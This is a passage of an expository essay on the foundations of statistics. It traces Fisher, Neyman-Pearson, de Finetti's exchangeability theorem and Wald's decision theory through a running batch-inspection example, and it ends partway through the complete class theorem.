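# Decision-theoretic foundations of statistics and their weak hold on statistical practice

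## Statistical inference and its rival methods before 1939

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about a population, or about the process behind some data, from a limited number of observations. A factory inspects a few items to judge a whole batch, and a medical researcher treats a few hundred patients to judge how a drug would work in other patients. Such conclusions can be wrong, and statisticians have long disagreed about what makes one method of reaching them better than another. Those who take a decision-theoretic approach treat a statistical method as a way of deciding what to do, or what to bet, under uncertainty, and they judge it by principles of rational decision.

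Three programmes gave this approach its mathematical form. From 1928 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti derived the laws of probability from coherence, the requirement that a person's betting odds never guarantee them a loss. Between 1939 and 1950 the mathematician Abraham Wald, working in the United States, built a general theory that ranks statistical methods by their risk, or average loss. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities (numbers for how much a person values each outcome) from a short list of axioms about preference.

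All three are normative theories of how people ought to infer or choose, whether or not anyone does. Axioms are statements that readers are asked to accept without proof, and the rest of a theory is deduced from them. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman (1937) compared rival systems of probability to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry. He wrote that each is legitimate if its postulates do not contradict one another, and that the choice between them is a matter of taste, influenced by convenience and the empirical facts.

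The theorems of de Finetti, Wald and Savage are strong and they hold, but they have changed little of what statisticians do. Most working statisticians still test hypotheses and report intervals by methods that were in print before Wald's first paper on decisions. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, quote economists who see almost no connection between decision theory and empirical work, and reply that hypothesis testing and estimation are both special cases of Wald's theory. They are right about the mathematics, but a method can fit a theory without anyone having chosen it for that reason. Understanding what the theorists hoped to justify or replace requires knowing the older methods as procedures.

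### A batch of goods and its likelihood

Suppose an inspector draws 20 items at random from a large batch and finds 4 defective. The contract allows at most 10 per cent of the batch to be defective. The sample has twice that proportion, but a sample this small will sometimes contain that many defective items even when the batch meets the contract.

The inspector wants to know *p*, the proportion of defective items in the whole batch. This unknown number is the parameter. For any given value of *p*, the probability of finding *x* defective items among 20 is

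C(20, *x*) · *p*^*x* · (1 − *p*)^(20 − *x*),

where C(20, *x*) counts the ways of choosing *x* items out of 20. Each value of *p* thus fixes one probability distribution over the possible results. The whole set of these distributions, one of which is supposed to have produced the data, is the statistical model.

Much of this vocabulary comes from Ronald Fisher, then chief statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) complained that his colleagues used the same word, such as "mean", for both the true value they wished to know and their estimate of it. He separated the two and added a new quantity, the likelihood. The likelihood of each value of *p* is the result of the formula above when *x* is fixed at 4, the number of defective items found. It is 0.090 at 10 per cent, 0.218 at 20 per cent and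 0.130 at 30 per cent. In Fisher's method of maximum likelihood, the estimate is the value of *p* with the highest likelihood, which here is 4/20.

A likelihood is not a probability of *p*. If A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. But Fisher wrote in *Inverse Probability* (1930) that the likelihood of "A or B" has no more meaning than "the stature of Jackson or Johnson", since one has to know which of the two is meant. Likelihoods can still be used to compare values of *p*. For example, 4 defective items in 20 are about 2.4 times as probable from a batch with 20 per cent defective as from one with 10 per cent.

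### Bayes's theorem and the distrust of priors

An inspector might want a more direct answer, the probability that this batch breaks the contract. To get it, he needs a prior, a probability distribution over *p* before he looks at the data. He then uses Bayes's theorem, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, to find the posterior, the distribution after he has seen the data. He multiplies the prior by the likelihood at each value of *p* and rescales the results so that the total is one. Statisticians who reason this way are now called Bayesians. In the 1920s the method was usually called inverse probability, because it reasons from effects back to causes.

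The traditional prior for someone who knows nothing was flat, with equal probability for equal ranges of *p*. With 4 defective items in 20, the posterior is then proportional to *p*^4 · (1 − *p*)^16. Its average is 5/22, or about 23 per cent, and the probability that *p* exceeds 10 per cent is 95 per cent. But the flat prior had already put 90 per cent of the probability above the contract limit before any items were inspected, so the case against the batch is weaker than it looks.

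Fisher used this kind of example to attack the flat prior. We could replace the proportion *p* with an angle *θ*, defined by sin *θ* = 2*p* − 1, which is more convenient for some purposes. A person who knows nothing about *p* also knows nothing about *θ*, and might as well spread the probability evenly over *θ*. But an even spread over *θ* puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1, so the same ignorance and the same data lead to a different posterior. The maximum-likelihood estimate of *p* is 20 per cent whichever scale is used.

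This change of scale makes little difference for the batch, but an informative prior makes much more. Suppose the producer's earlier batches averaged 5 per cent defective and about one in seven exceeded the limit (a prior proportional to (1 − *p*)^18 has these properties).

| Prior | Probability that *p* exceeds 10%, before inspection | After 4 defective in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in *p* | 90% | 95% |
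| Flat in *θ* | 80% | 92% |
| Record of good batches | 14% | 65% |

Fisher accepted the last row, provided that the record was real. He wrote in 1930 that if we know how often nature or a factory produces each value of the parameter, the calculation is "a perfectly direct argument" about frequencies. He objected to inventing such a record where none exists. In 1922 he had argued that calling two hypotheses equally probable from the start amounts to claiming that our universe was picked at random from a collection of universes, with each hypothesis true in half of them. Moreover, splitting one hypothesis into two by an irrelevant distinction, and again giving every case equal weight, raises its probability from one half to two thirds for no reason.

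Neyman and Pearson (1928) also argued, in *On the use and interpretation of certain test criteria*, that the problem itself supplies a prior only in exceptional cases and that assuming a constant one is arbitrary. Fisher (1925) told biologists in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, his handbook for laboratory workers, that inverse probability "must be wholly rejected". In his 1930 paper, he also objected that treating cases as equally probable whenever we see no reason to think otherwise "reduces all probability to a subjective judgment". De Finetti would make the subjective view of probability that Fisher was criticizing the foundation of his theory.

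Inverse probability had lasted for more than a century, with Laplace and Gauss among its users. Fisher thought it had survived because its critics had offered scientists no other way to learn from experience. By 1930 he believed he could offer one.

### Fisher's significance tests

A significance test requires no prior. The experimenter states a null hypothesis exact enough to fix the probability of every possible result, then calculates the p-value, which is how often results at least as extreme as the observed one would occur if the hypothesis were true.

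For the batch, the null hypothesis is that *p* is 10 per cent, the highest rate the contract allows. The probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 defective items are then 0.122, 0.270, 0.285 and 0.190, which add up to 0.867. The p-value is the probability of 4 or more, which is 0.133.

Fisher explained why more extreme results also count with the example of a lady who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. His 1935 text was reprinted as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956). The lady tastes eight cups, four of each kind, and must pick out the four that received the milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a taster with no such ability has a 1 in 70 chance of getting everything right and a 16 in 70 chance of getting three of each kind right. To judge the second result, Fisher adds the chance of a perfect score and obtains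 17 in 70. He argued that a result is not significant merely because it is rare, if chance would often produce a better one.

Experimenters usually ignored any result with a p-value above 5 per cent, a convention that Fisher described as convenient. By that standard, the inspector has no significant evidence against the batch. He has not shown that the batch is good either, because Fisher held that an experiment can disprove a null hypothesis but never establish it. Fisher also did not think that one striking result could settle a scientific question. He considered a phenomenon demonstrable when we know how to run an experiment that will rarely fail to give a significant result.

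With a flat prior, the probability that the batch meets the contract was about 5 per cent. The p-value of 0.133 is a different quantity and does not contradict this. It describes the samples to expect given a value of *p*, whereas the posterior describes *p* given one sample and depends on a prior. But an inspector deciding whether to send the goods back will notice that the p-value gives little reason to reject the batch, while the posterior seems to give a strong one.

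### Neyman and Pearson's rules of behaviour

Fisher's inspector counts defective items because that seems the obvious choice. In harder problems it was less clear which feature of the data a test should use. According to Lehmann (1992), in *Introduction to Neyman and Pearson (1933)*, nineteenth-century users of tests had chosen it by intuition. Neyman and the English statistician Egon Pearson wanted a reason to prefer one test to another.

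Neyman and Pearson changed the purpose of testing. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they doubted that any test based on probability could, by itself, give valuable evidence about the truth of a particular hypothesis. They proposed instead to look for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not lead us wrong too often in the long run. This frequentist approach judges a method by how often it errs over repeated use and assigns no probabilities to hypotheses.

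A rule of this kind can fail in two ways. The inspector may reject a batch that meets the contract, which is a Type I error (rejecting a true null hypothesis), or accept one that breaks it, which is a Type II error (failing to reject a false one). To calculate the second error rate, he must specify an alternative, such as a batch with 30 per cent defective. If he rejects whenever he finds 5 or more defective items in 20, he will reject 4.3 per cent of batches that are 10 per cent defective and 76 per cent of batches that are 30 per cent defective. The second figure is the power of the test against that alternative. A batch with 20 per cent defective, twice the permitted share, would usually pass, because the power against it is only 37 per cent.

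Neyman and Pearson proved that, when both hypotheses are fully specified, no rule with the same Type I error rate detects the alternative more often than one that rejects exactly those samples whose probability under the alternative is at least some fixed multiple *c* of their probability under the null. If the samples shared by this rejection set and any rival set with the same Type I error rate are removed, the two remainders have the same probability, *d*, under the null. Under the alternative, the first remainder has probability at least *cd*, because every sample in it meets the threshold, and the rival remainder has probability at most *cd*, because every sample in it falls short. The first rule therefore detects the alternative at least as often.

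In the batch example, each additional defective item multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 27/7, or nearly four, so the best rule is to reject when the count is high. The same rule is best against every alternative above 10 per cent. Neyman and Pearson pointed out that in such cases even exact knowledge of the prior probabilities could not improve the test. This is true only once the Type I error rate has been fixed, and a producer's good record might well be a reason to fix it at a different level.

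With 4 defective items, the inspector who follows the rule accepts the batch. It makes no difference to him whether the p-value was 0.133 or 0.6. For Fisher, the p-value measured the evidence in this experiment. He held that an error of the second kind had no meaning for a simple test of significance, where the null hypothesis supplies the only available probabilities. Neyman (1956) answered in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* that no purely probabilistic theory of tests was possible without alternative hypotheses. The two were then quarrelling bitterly over whether scientists make decisions at all.

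Neyman extended the same reasoning to estimation. A confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a procedure that captures the true parameter in a stated proportion of repeated samples, usually 95 per cent. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, published charts for reading off such limits for a proportion. If 4 items in a sample of 20 are defective, the exact 95 per cent limits for the proportion defective in the whole batch are about 6 and 44 per cent. The 95 per cent is the procedure's success rate over repeated samples, not the probability that this batch's proportion lies between those limits. Neyman regarded the proportion as an unknown constant, no more random than the thousandth decimal of π, so its probability of lying in a given range is either 0 or 1.

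Lehmann writes in *Jerzy Neyman* that Neyman's way of working, in which the statistician states a mathematical problem and derives the optimal procedure as its solution, became the dominant approach in theoretical statistics over the following decades. But the 1933 theory did not settle how to weigh the two types of error against each other. If the inspector rejects at 4 defective items instead of 5, his Type I error rate rises from 4.3 to 13.3 per cent, and his chance of passing the 30 per cent batch falls from 24 to 11 per cent. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice to deciding how many votes a court should need to convict a prisoner, which depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals. They said that the mathematician could show how to control the two errors, but the investigator had to choose the balance between them.

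Doubling the inspection to 40 items, and rejecting the batch if 8 or more are defective, would also reduce both error rates to about 5 per cent. Engineers at the time were already considering the cost of inspection. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out plans that protected the consumer at minimum inspection expense. Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, later objected to the common practice of fixing the two error rates in advance, which he considered unacceptable unless the rates varied with batch size and the other quantities in the problem. A wrong decision about a batch of 100,000 items costs more than one about a batch of 500, and a 5 per cent error rate does not reflect that difference.

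## De Finetti on betting odds and exchangeability, 1928 to 1937

Bruno de Finetti welcomed the subjectivity that Fisher objected to. He never took a course in probability or statistics, according to Cifarelli and Regazzini's *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (1996). A paper on heredity drew him to probability while he was a student in Milan, and after graduating in 1927 he went to work at the national statistical institute in Rome, whose head thought probabilities were frequencies. De Finetti said that by April 1928, when he was 21, he had written a complete theory in which a probability is one person's degree of belief. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had worked out much the same idea in 1926, but his paper appeared only in 1931, and de Finetti seems not to have read it until after he published his own main statement, *La prévision* (1937).

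### Probability as a price

Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. De Finetti asks a person to name a single price at which he would either buy or sell this ticket. An opponent then decides whether the person must buy or sell, and for how large a stake. If the person names 60p, his probability of rain is 0.60. He has no reason to name a price above or below the one he thinks fair, because he doesn't know which side of the bet he will be on.

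The stakes have to be small compared with the bettor's wealth. A man with £500 in savings might well refuse to bet it all on the weather, even at odds he considers fair. Ramsey worried that people would not take trouble over small sums, and measured stakes in utility instead of money. The philosopher Donald Gillies, in *The subjective theory* (2000), prefers de Finetti's money bets because people can actually make them. De Finetti used to have his students quote prices on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, since he knew the most about football.

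A person's prices for different tickets can conflict. Suppose he names 60p for a ticket on rain and 60p for a ticket on no rain. The opponent sells him both for £1.20. Exactly one ticket pays £1, so he loses 20p whatever the weather. If he names 30p for each, he sells both to the opponent for 60p and pays out £1, losing 40p. He avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to £1. A set of bets that guarantees someone a loss is a Dutch book, and prices are coherent if no opponent can make a Dutch book against them.

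De Finetti proved in 1931 that the familiar laws of probability follow from coherence, as Mundici (2021) explains in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*. Prices are coherent if and only if they satisfy three conditions:

- Every price lies between 0 and £1, and a ticket on something certain costs £1.
- If exactly one of several events must happen, the prices of tickets on them add up to £1.
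- The price of a ticket on "E and F", as a fraction of £1, is the price for F multiplied by the price for E given F.

The last condition involves a conditional ticket, which is cancelled and refunded if F does not happen. Suppose someone prices F at 50p and E given F at 60p, but prices "E and F" at 40p when the rule requires 30p. The opponent sells him a ticket on "E and F" and buys from him a conditional ticket and six-tenths of a ticket on F.

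| What happens | Buys "E and F" for 40p | Sells "E given F" for 60p | Sells 0.6 of "F" for 30p | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | +60p | −40p | −30p | −10p |
| F without E | −40p | +60p | −30p | −10p |
| No F | −40p | 0 | +30p | −10p |

Conversely, if a person's prices obey the laws of probability, an opponent cannot be sure of winning. Whatever stakes he chooses, his gains under the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that the person's prices give to those outcomes, add up to zero. They could not do so if he gained in every case.

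Bayes's theorem follows from the multiplication rule, because "E and F" has the same price whether one starts from E or from F. But all these bets are made at the same time, so the theorem does not prove that someone who later learns F must price E at 60p. That follows only if he also intends to keep to the conditional price he named beforehand.

De Finetti applied the sure-loss argument only to finite collections of bets, so he refused to extend the addition law to infinitely many events, although the standard axioms do. Gillies thinks he was wrong, because the same argument gives the extended law if people can bet on infinitely many events and only a finite amount of money changes hands.

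Coherence constrains a person's betting prices very little. He may price a £1 bet on rain in the Sahara at 99p, as long as he prices the same bet on a dry day at 1p. In lectures he gave in 1979, de Finetti said that he might find a perfectly coherent person's opinions absurd and wonder whether the man was crazy. Williamson (2009) discusses these lectures in his *Review of Bruno de Finetti's 'Philosophical Lectures on Probability'*.

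By then he had also given up bets as the foundation of the theory, partly because a bet is a game against an opponent who may have beliefs of his own. He replaced them with scoring rules, which penalize a forecaster according to what happens. With the quadratic rule, someone who announces the probability *q* loses (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. If the forecaster's real probability is *p*, the expected penalty is

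*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. Honesty is then the best policy even with no opponent.

Many philosophers have objected that avoiding a sure loss is a practical reason to obey the laws of probability but has no bearing on whether one's beliefs are accurate. Berkovitz replies, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, that this objection begs the question, because de Finetti regarded probabilities as instruments for coping with uncertainty. This seems a fair defence of de Finetti, but it will not persuade a scientist who has no plans to bet and wants to know how strongly the data support a hypothesis.

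### Exchangeable trials and the unknown chance

Some probabilities do not seem to be anyone's opinion. Physicists can calculate the probability that an atom of a uranium isotope will decay within a year, and doctors try to estimate the unknown probability that a treatment will work. If probabilities are degrees of belief, it is hard to see how people could fail to know their own. De Finetti responded by describing the beliefs that lead people to talk about probabilities this way.

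Suppose a doctor gives a treatment to one patient after another and records 1 for each recovery and 0 for each failure. The results are exchangeable for her if she gives the same probability to every ordering of the same results. With three patients and two recoveries, she considers 011, 101 and 110 equally probable. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, points out that under this judgment *N* numbers are enough to fix the probabilities of all 2^*N* possible sequences. For ten patients she needs 10 numbers instead of 1,023.

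Exchangeable results need not be independent. Someone who thought the results were independent, with a known probability of recovery, would learn nothing about the eleventh patient from the first ten.

De Finetti's representation theorem says what exchangeable beliefs look like when the sequence could go on for ever. For any results *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ that include *s* recoveries,

Pr(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = ∫ *p*^*s* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*) d*F*(*p*),

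where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and *F* is a probability distribution over *p*. The expression inside the integral is the probability of these results if the patients recover independently, each with chance *p*. The theorem therefore says that the doctor's beliefs are an average, or mixture, of such cases, with the weights given by *F*. She bets exactly as if there were an unknown chance *p* and she had a prior for it, even if she has never thought about either. *F* also has a direct meaning, since it describes her beliefs about the proportion of patients who will recover in the long run.

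To see why this is true, suppose the doctor will eventually treat a million patients and knows how many will recover. All orderings of the results are equally probable, so the first ten results are like ten balls drawn without replacement from an urn of a million marked balls. With so many balls, these draws are almost the same as draws with replacement, which are independent. The doctor doesn't actually know how many patients will recover, so she averages over her beliefs about that number. The approximation becomes exact as the number of patients grows without limit.

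Suppose *F* is uniform and 7 of the first 10 patients recover. The probability of that particular sequence is the integral of *p*⁷(1 − *p*)³, which is 1/1,320. The probability of the same sequence followed by another recovery is the integral of *p*⁸(1 − *p*)³, which is 1/1,980. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next patient recovers, which is 8/12, or about 67 per cent. In general, after *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success on the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the inspector who found 4 defective items in 20, this is 5/22, the posterior average under the flat prior.

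A Pólya urn gives the same predictions without an unknown chance. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is returned together with another of the same colour. After 7 reds in 10 draws, it holds 8 red balls and 4 black ones, so the probability of red is again 8/12. The draws are exchangeable, and the theorem yields the uniform *F* without anyone having assumed it. Poirier follows de Finetti in calling the parameter a "mathematical fiction" that helps people organize their predictions.

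De Finetti's theory also changes how Fisher's objection to flat priors applies. A uniform *F* means the doctor considers every possible number of recoveries equally probable, so 0 in 20 is as likely as 10 in 20. This is a definite opinion about things she can observe, and it does not depend on the scale used for *p*. Few inspectors would hold the corresponding opinion about a batch of ordinary goods. The flat prior has no special status in de Finetti's theory, and nobody is required to start from it.

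### Agreement between believers

The theorem connects subjective probability to frequentist statistics. Everyone who judges the trials exchangeable uses the same likelihood and differs only in *F*. They all assign probability 1 to the proportion of successes converging to some limit. Frequentists such as Neyman also believe in that limit but treat it as a fixed constant.

People with different priors can also come to agree. Suppose a second, sceptical doctor expects only about 5 per cent of patients to recover. This doctor's prior is proportional to (1 − *p*)^18, the same prior that the inspector based on his record of good batches. Both doctors see the same results.

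| Recoveries seen so far | Next recovery, flat prior | Next recovery, sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| None treated yet | 50% | 5% |
| 7 of 10 | 67% | 27% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 59% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 69% |

After ten patients they still disagree badly, which is a problem if they must decide then whether to continue the treatment. They eventually converge only because neither ruled out any range of recovery rates at the start. A third doctor who was certain that the rate was below 10 per cent would still predict a rate below 10 per cent after a thousand patients.

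The doctors' certainty that the frequency will settle is also a fact about their beliefs, as Poirier stresses. It does not guarantee that the frequency will settle among real patients, or that the predictions will be good.

### Where the theorem fails

Real sequences are finite, and the theorem can fail for short ones. If both balls are drawn without replacement from an urn that holds one white and one black ball, white-then-black and black-then-white each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent, identically distributed draws gives these probabilities. To make two whites impossible, the mixture would have to put all its weight on a zero chance of white, which would make two blacks certain.

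The error is small in a long sequence. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) considered the first *k* results in an exchangeable sequence of length *n*. For results of 0 or 1, they proved that some mixture gives every event a probability within 4*k*/*n* of the correct one. If the inspector takes 20 items, the error is at most 0.0008 for a batch of 100,000 and at most 0.16 for a batch of 500. They also showed that the error cannot in general shrink faster than *k*/*n*. When the results can take infinitely many values, their bound is *k*(*k* − 1)/*n*. In *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) measured the error by relative entropy and found tight bounds that do not depend on the number of possible values.

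The order or type of trial often matters, and beliefs may then be only partially exchangeable. A doctor may consider the men exchangeable with one another and the women exchangeable with one another, but not men with women. She then needs a joint distribution over two recovery rates, and what she learns about the men affects her predictions for the women only to the extent that this distribution makes the two rates dependent. A weather forecaster might give equal probability to any two sequences of days that start in the same state and have the same number of each kind of day-to-day transition (wet to dry, dry to wet, wet to wet and dry to dry). If the weather keeps returning to its first state, the forecaster's beliefs are a mixture of Markov chains, in each of which tomorrow's probabilities depend only on today's weather.

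Gillies has a more basic complaint. He argues that people can safely treat trials as exchangeable only when they already know that the trials are objectively independent, so de Finetti has tacitly assumed the objective notion he wanted to explain away. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, gives an example of the danger. Twenty coin flips come out HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. Most people would now expect another H. But someone with exchangeable beliefs must make the same prediction she would have made after ten heads and ten tails in any other order. With a uniform *F*, her probability for heads is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 after a thousand perfect alternations.

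A subjectivist can reply that exchangeability does not require independence, since balls drawn without replacement are exchangeable but dependent. De Finetti also did not recommend judging events exchangeable when one has reasons against it, and someone who suspects a pattern should not make that judgment. Berkovitz reads him as expecting probabilities to come from careful inductive reasoning that uses all the available information.

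This answers the charge of circularity, but in practice a person who has fully committed to exchangeability cannot learn from any data that it was a mistake. Schwarz suggests that she reserve some probability for a finite list of patterned sequences and apply de Finetti's theorem to the rest. That would work for the alternating coin, but it means that a careful person's beliefs as a whole are rarely exchangeable, and that she has to think of the possible patterns beforehand.

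### What statisticians took from the theorem

The left side of de Finetti's formula contains only observable results, while the right side contains a likelihood and a prior. De Finetti cared most about the left side, but Poirier observes that most researchers work on the right and that econometricians rarely discuss the theorem at all. Bayesian statisticians adopted the word "exchangeable", usually to say that they have no information that distinguishes one unit from another. They then choose a model and a prior much as they would have without the theorem. *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, describes a committed Bayesian's resolution for 2020 to understand why the theorem matters, since the equation seemed to state the obvious.

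De Finetti's difficult prose may have contributed to this neglect. Cifarelli and Regazzini quote the statistician Richard Barlow, who in 1992 called de Finetti's overall influence "still minimal" and suggested that few English-speaking mathematicians had really tried to interpret him. De Finetti credited Leonard Savage with turning his work from a "harmless heresy" into a heresy that the statistical establishment had to confront.

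His emphasis on prediction has recently revived. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, argue that we are uncertain about a parameter only because we have not seen the rest of the population, so they simulate the missing observations. The Pólya urn, for example, holds 8 red and 4 black balls after 7 successes in 10 draws. If we keep drawing for thousands of turns, the proportion of red balls settles down, but at a different value in each run. Over many runs these values average 2/3, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and their distribution is exactly the posterior that Bayes's theorem gives for a uniform prior. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that this equivalence holds quite generally.

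Fong and colleagues then drop the prior and the likelihood. The statistician chooses a rule for predicting the next observation and a way to update it, then repeatedly simulates an observation from the rule and updates the rule. The simulated estimates have to converge, and one way to ensure this is to make them a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. The urn's proportion of red balls is a martingale. It is now 8/12 and will be either 9/13 or 8/13 after the next draw, with an expected value of 8/12. The rule need not make the observations exchangeable, so the method drops de Finetti's central assumption but keeps his focus on what can be observed.

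Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, show that the martingale condition alone fixes the average of the posterior but not its shape, which matters for predicting several events together. Suppose that a component's failure rate is 10 per cent on average. If the rate is known to be exactly 10 per cent, four components all fail with probability 1 in 10,000. If it is equally likely to be 1 or 19 per cent, the probability is more than six times as high. Two methods can therefore satisfy the condition and start from the same estimate, yet disagree about the probability of such runs. This does not undermine a method that specifies every step of the simulation, since those steps together determine the probability of any run of events.

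Statisticians are extending the approach quickly. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) lists versions from 2025 for quantile regression, time series and mixture models, and *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) uses it to sort data into groups. In many earlier versions, the estimates depended on the order of the data. Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson (2026) remove this defect in *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares*, although their simulated observations become exchangeable only in the long run. In simulations and on American health-survey data about blood fats, their method was about as accurate as a full Bayesian analysis and required much less computation.

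Fong and colleagues argue, as de Finetti did, that people should not have to state beliefs about parameters that may not correspond to anything in the world. They also recommend their method for its speed, which is a large part of its appeal. It avoids the slow simulations that Bayesian computation usually requires and runs well on graphics processors.

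## Wald's theory of statistical decisions, 1939 to 1950

De Finetti's theory begins with one person's opinions, but Abraham Wald wanted a theory that would work for a statistician with no prior. He was a geometer from Cluj, in what is now Romania, who had trained in Vienna and lost his post there when the Nazis took over Austria in 1938. Schneeweiss (2005) recounts in *Abraham Wald* that Wald reached the United States that year, and that most of the relatives who stayed behind were murdered. In 1939, at Columbia University, he published a paper that treated testing and estimation as two cases of one general problem. He worked on that problem until he died in a plane crash in 1950.

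Neyman (1962), in *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, used genetics as a rare example of a problem that comes with a prior. When a hybrid plant fertilizes itself, Mendel's laws give an offspring that shows the dominant trait a prior probability of 1/3 of being purebred and 2/3 of being hybrid. No such law gives probabilities for the number of defective items in a batch or for whether a new chemical will cure cancer. Neyman thought that treating these quantities as random did "some violence against common sense". He was too strict about batches, because a factory's records can supply a prior for them.

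### Comparing rules by their risk

A decision problem in Wald's sense has four parts, which Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, lists as the available actions, the possible states of the world, a loss function and an experiment. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every batch is either 10 or 30 per cent defective. The inspector's problem then looks like this:

- The state *θ* is 10 per cent defective (a good batch) or 30 per cent (a bad one).
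- The action *a* is to accept the batch or to send it back.
- The loss L(*θ*, *a*) is £1,000 if he sends back a good batch, £2,000 if he accepts a bad one, and nothing otherwise.
- The experiment is to inspect 20 items and count the defective ones, *x*.

A decision rule *δ* picks an action for each possible count. Its risk is its expected loss in a given state,

R(*θ*, *δ*) = Σ L(*θ*, *δ*(*x*)) · Pr(*x* | *θ*),

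where the sum runs over all possible counts. A rule usually has a low risk in some states and a high one in others. A statistician with a prior *π* can average over the states to get the Bayes risk,

r(*π*, *δ*) = Σ *π*(*θ*) · R(*θ*, *δ*),

and a statistician without one can look at the maximum risk, the largest value of R(*θ*, *δ*) in any state. A Bayes rule has the smallest possible Bayes risk for its prior, and a minimax rule has the smallest possible maximum risk.

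| Send back if the count is at least | Risk, good batch | Risk, bad batch | Bayes risk if six batches in seven are good | Maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £323 | £71 | £287 | £323 |
| 4 | £133 | £214 | £145 | £214 |
| 5 | £43 | £475 | £105 | £475 |
| 6 | £11 | £833 | £129 | £833 |

An inspector who believes that six batches in seven are good should send a batch back once 5 defective items are found. An inspector who wants to limit the worst-case risk should send it back at 4. Neither should decide by tossing a coin. That rule has risks of £500 and £1,000 in the two states, and sending batches back at 4 has a lower risk in both, so tossing a coin is inadmissible.

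The theory does not supply the losses. Wald wrote in 1939 that choosing them was not a matter for mathematics or statistics, although they could often be measured in money. After wartime work on tests that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, he added the cost of the observations to the risk.

The older methods fit into this scheme. If every wrong decision in a test has a loss of 1, the risk in each state is the Type I or Type II error rate. In estimation the action is to name a number *a*, and with squared-error loss, (*a* − *θ*)², the risk is the mean squared error. Armstrong and colleagues add that a confidence interval can count as a decision, with a loss that depends on its length and on whether it contains the parameter.

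Wald's general theorems at first required the loss to vary continuously with the state, which excluded some ordinary tests. In a test of whether a normal mean is exactly zero, the loss from accepting the hypothesis jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the mean differs from zero. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, reworked the theory to allow such losses.

A statistician can also use Wald's scheme to work out which losses would justify a conventional error rate. Sending batches back at 5 defective items keeps the Type I error rate just under the usual 5 per cent. If the inspector thinks good and bad batches are equally common, this rule is best only when wrongly sending a batch back costs between 1.5 and 5.6 times as much as wrongly accepting one. In his case wrongly accepting a batch costs more, so he would do better to send batches back at 4.

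### The game against Nature

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved a theorem about games in which one player wins whatever the other loses. Wald described a statistical decision as such a game. The statistician chooses a rule, Nature chooses the state, and the risk is what the statistician loses. Wald admitted that Nature can hardly want to harm anyone. But the statistician does not know what Nature has chosen, so Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk. Opinions differ on how much Wald's 1939 proposal to minimize the maximum risk owed to von Neumann, according to the entry *Abraham Wald* (2008) in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences.

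Players in von Neumann's games may choose at random, and doing so also helps the inspector. If he sends back every batch with 4 or more defective items and a random 24 per cent of those with exactly 3, his risk is £179 whether the batch is good or bad, and no rule has a lower maximum risk. When Nature chooses at random, its strategy is a prior. The worst prior for the inspector, called the least favourable prior, makes 43 per cent of batches good, and no rule has a Bayes risk below £179 against it. The two amounts are equal by von Neumann's theorem, so the minimax rule is also a Bayes rule for this prior.

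Wald's theory was meant to do without priors, but he relied on them in his proofs. He insisted in 1950 that they served "merely as mathematical tools" and that he was not assuming any prior actually existed.

### The complete class theorem

Wald called a class of rules complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside it has risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. A statistician can then ignore the rules outside the class. In 1947 he proved that, under certain conditions, the Bayes rules form a complete class.

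The theorem is simplest when there are finitely many states and the losses are finite. In that case, as Duanmu and Roy (2016) explain in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state a positive probability.

With two states, one can prove the main part with a picture. Plot each rule as a point, with its risk for a good batch on the horizontal axis and its risk for a bad batch on the vertical axis. If the inspector chooses between two rules at random, his risks are weighted averages of theirs, so his point lies on the straight line between them. The set of all these points, called the risk set, is therefore convex, so it has no dents or holes.

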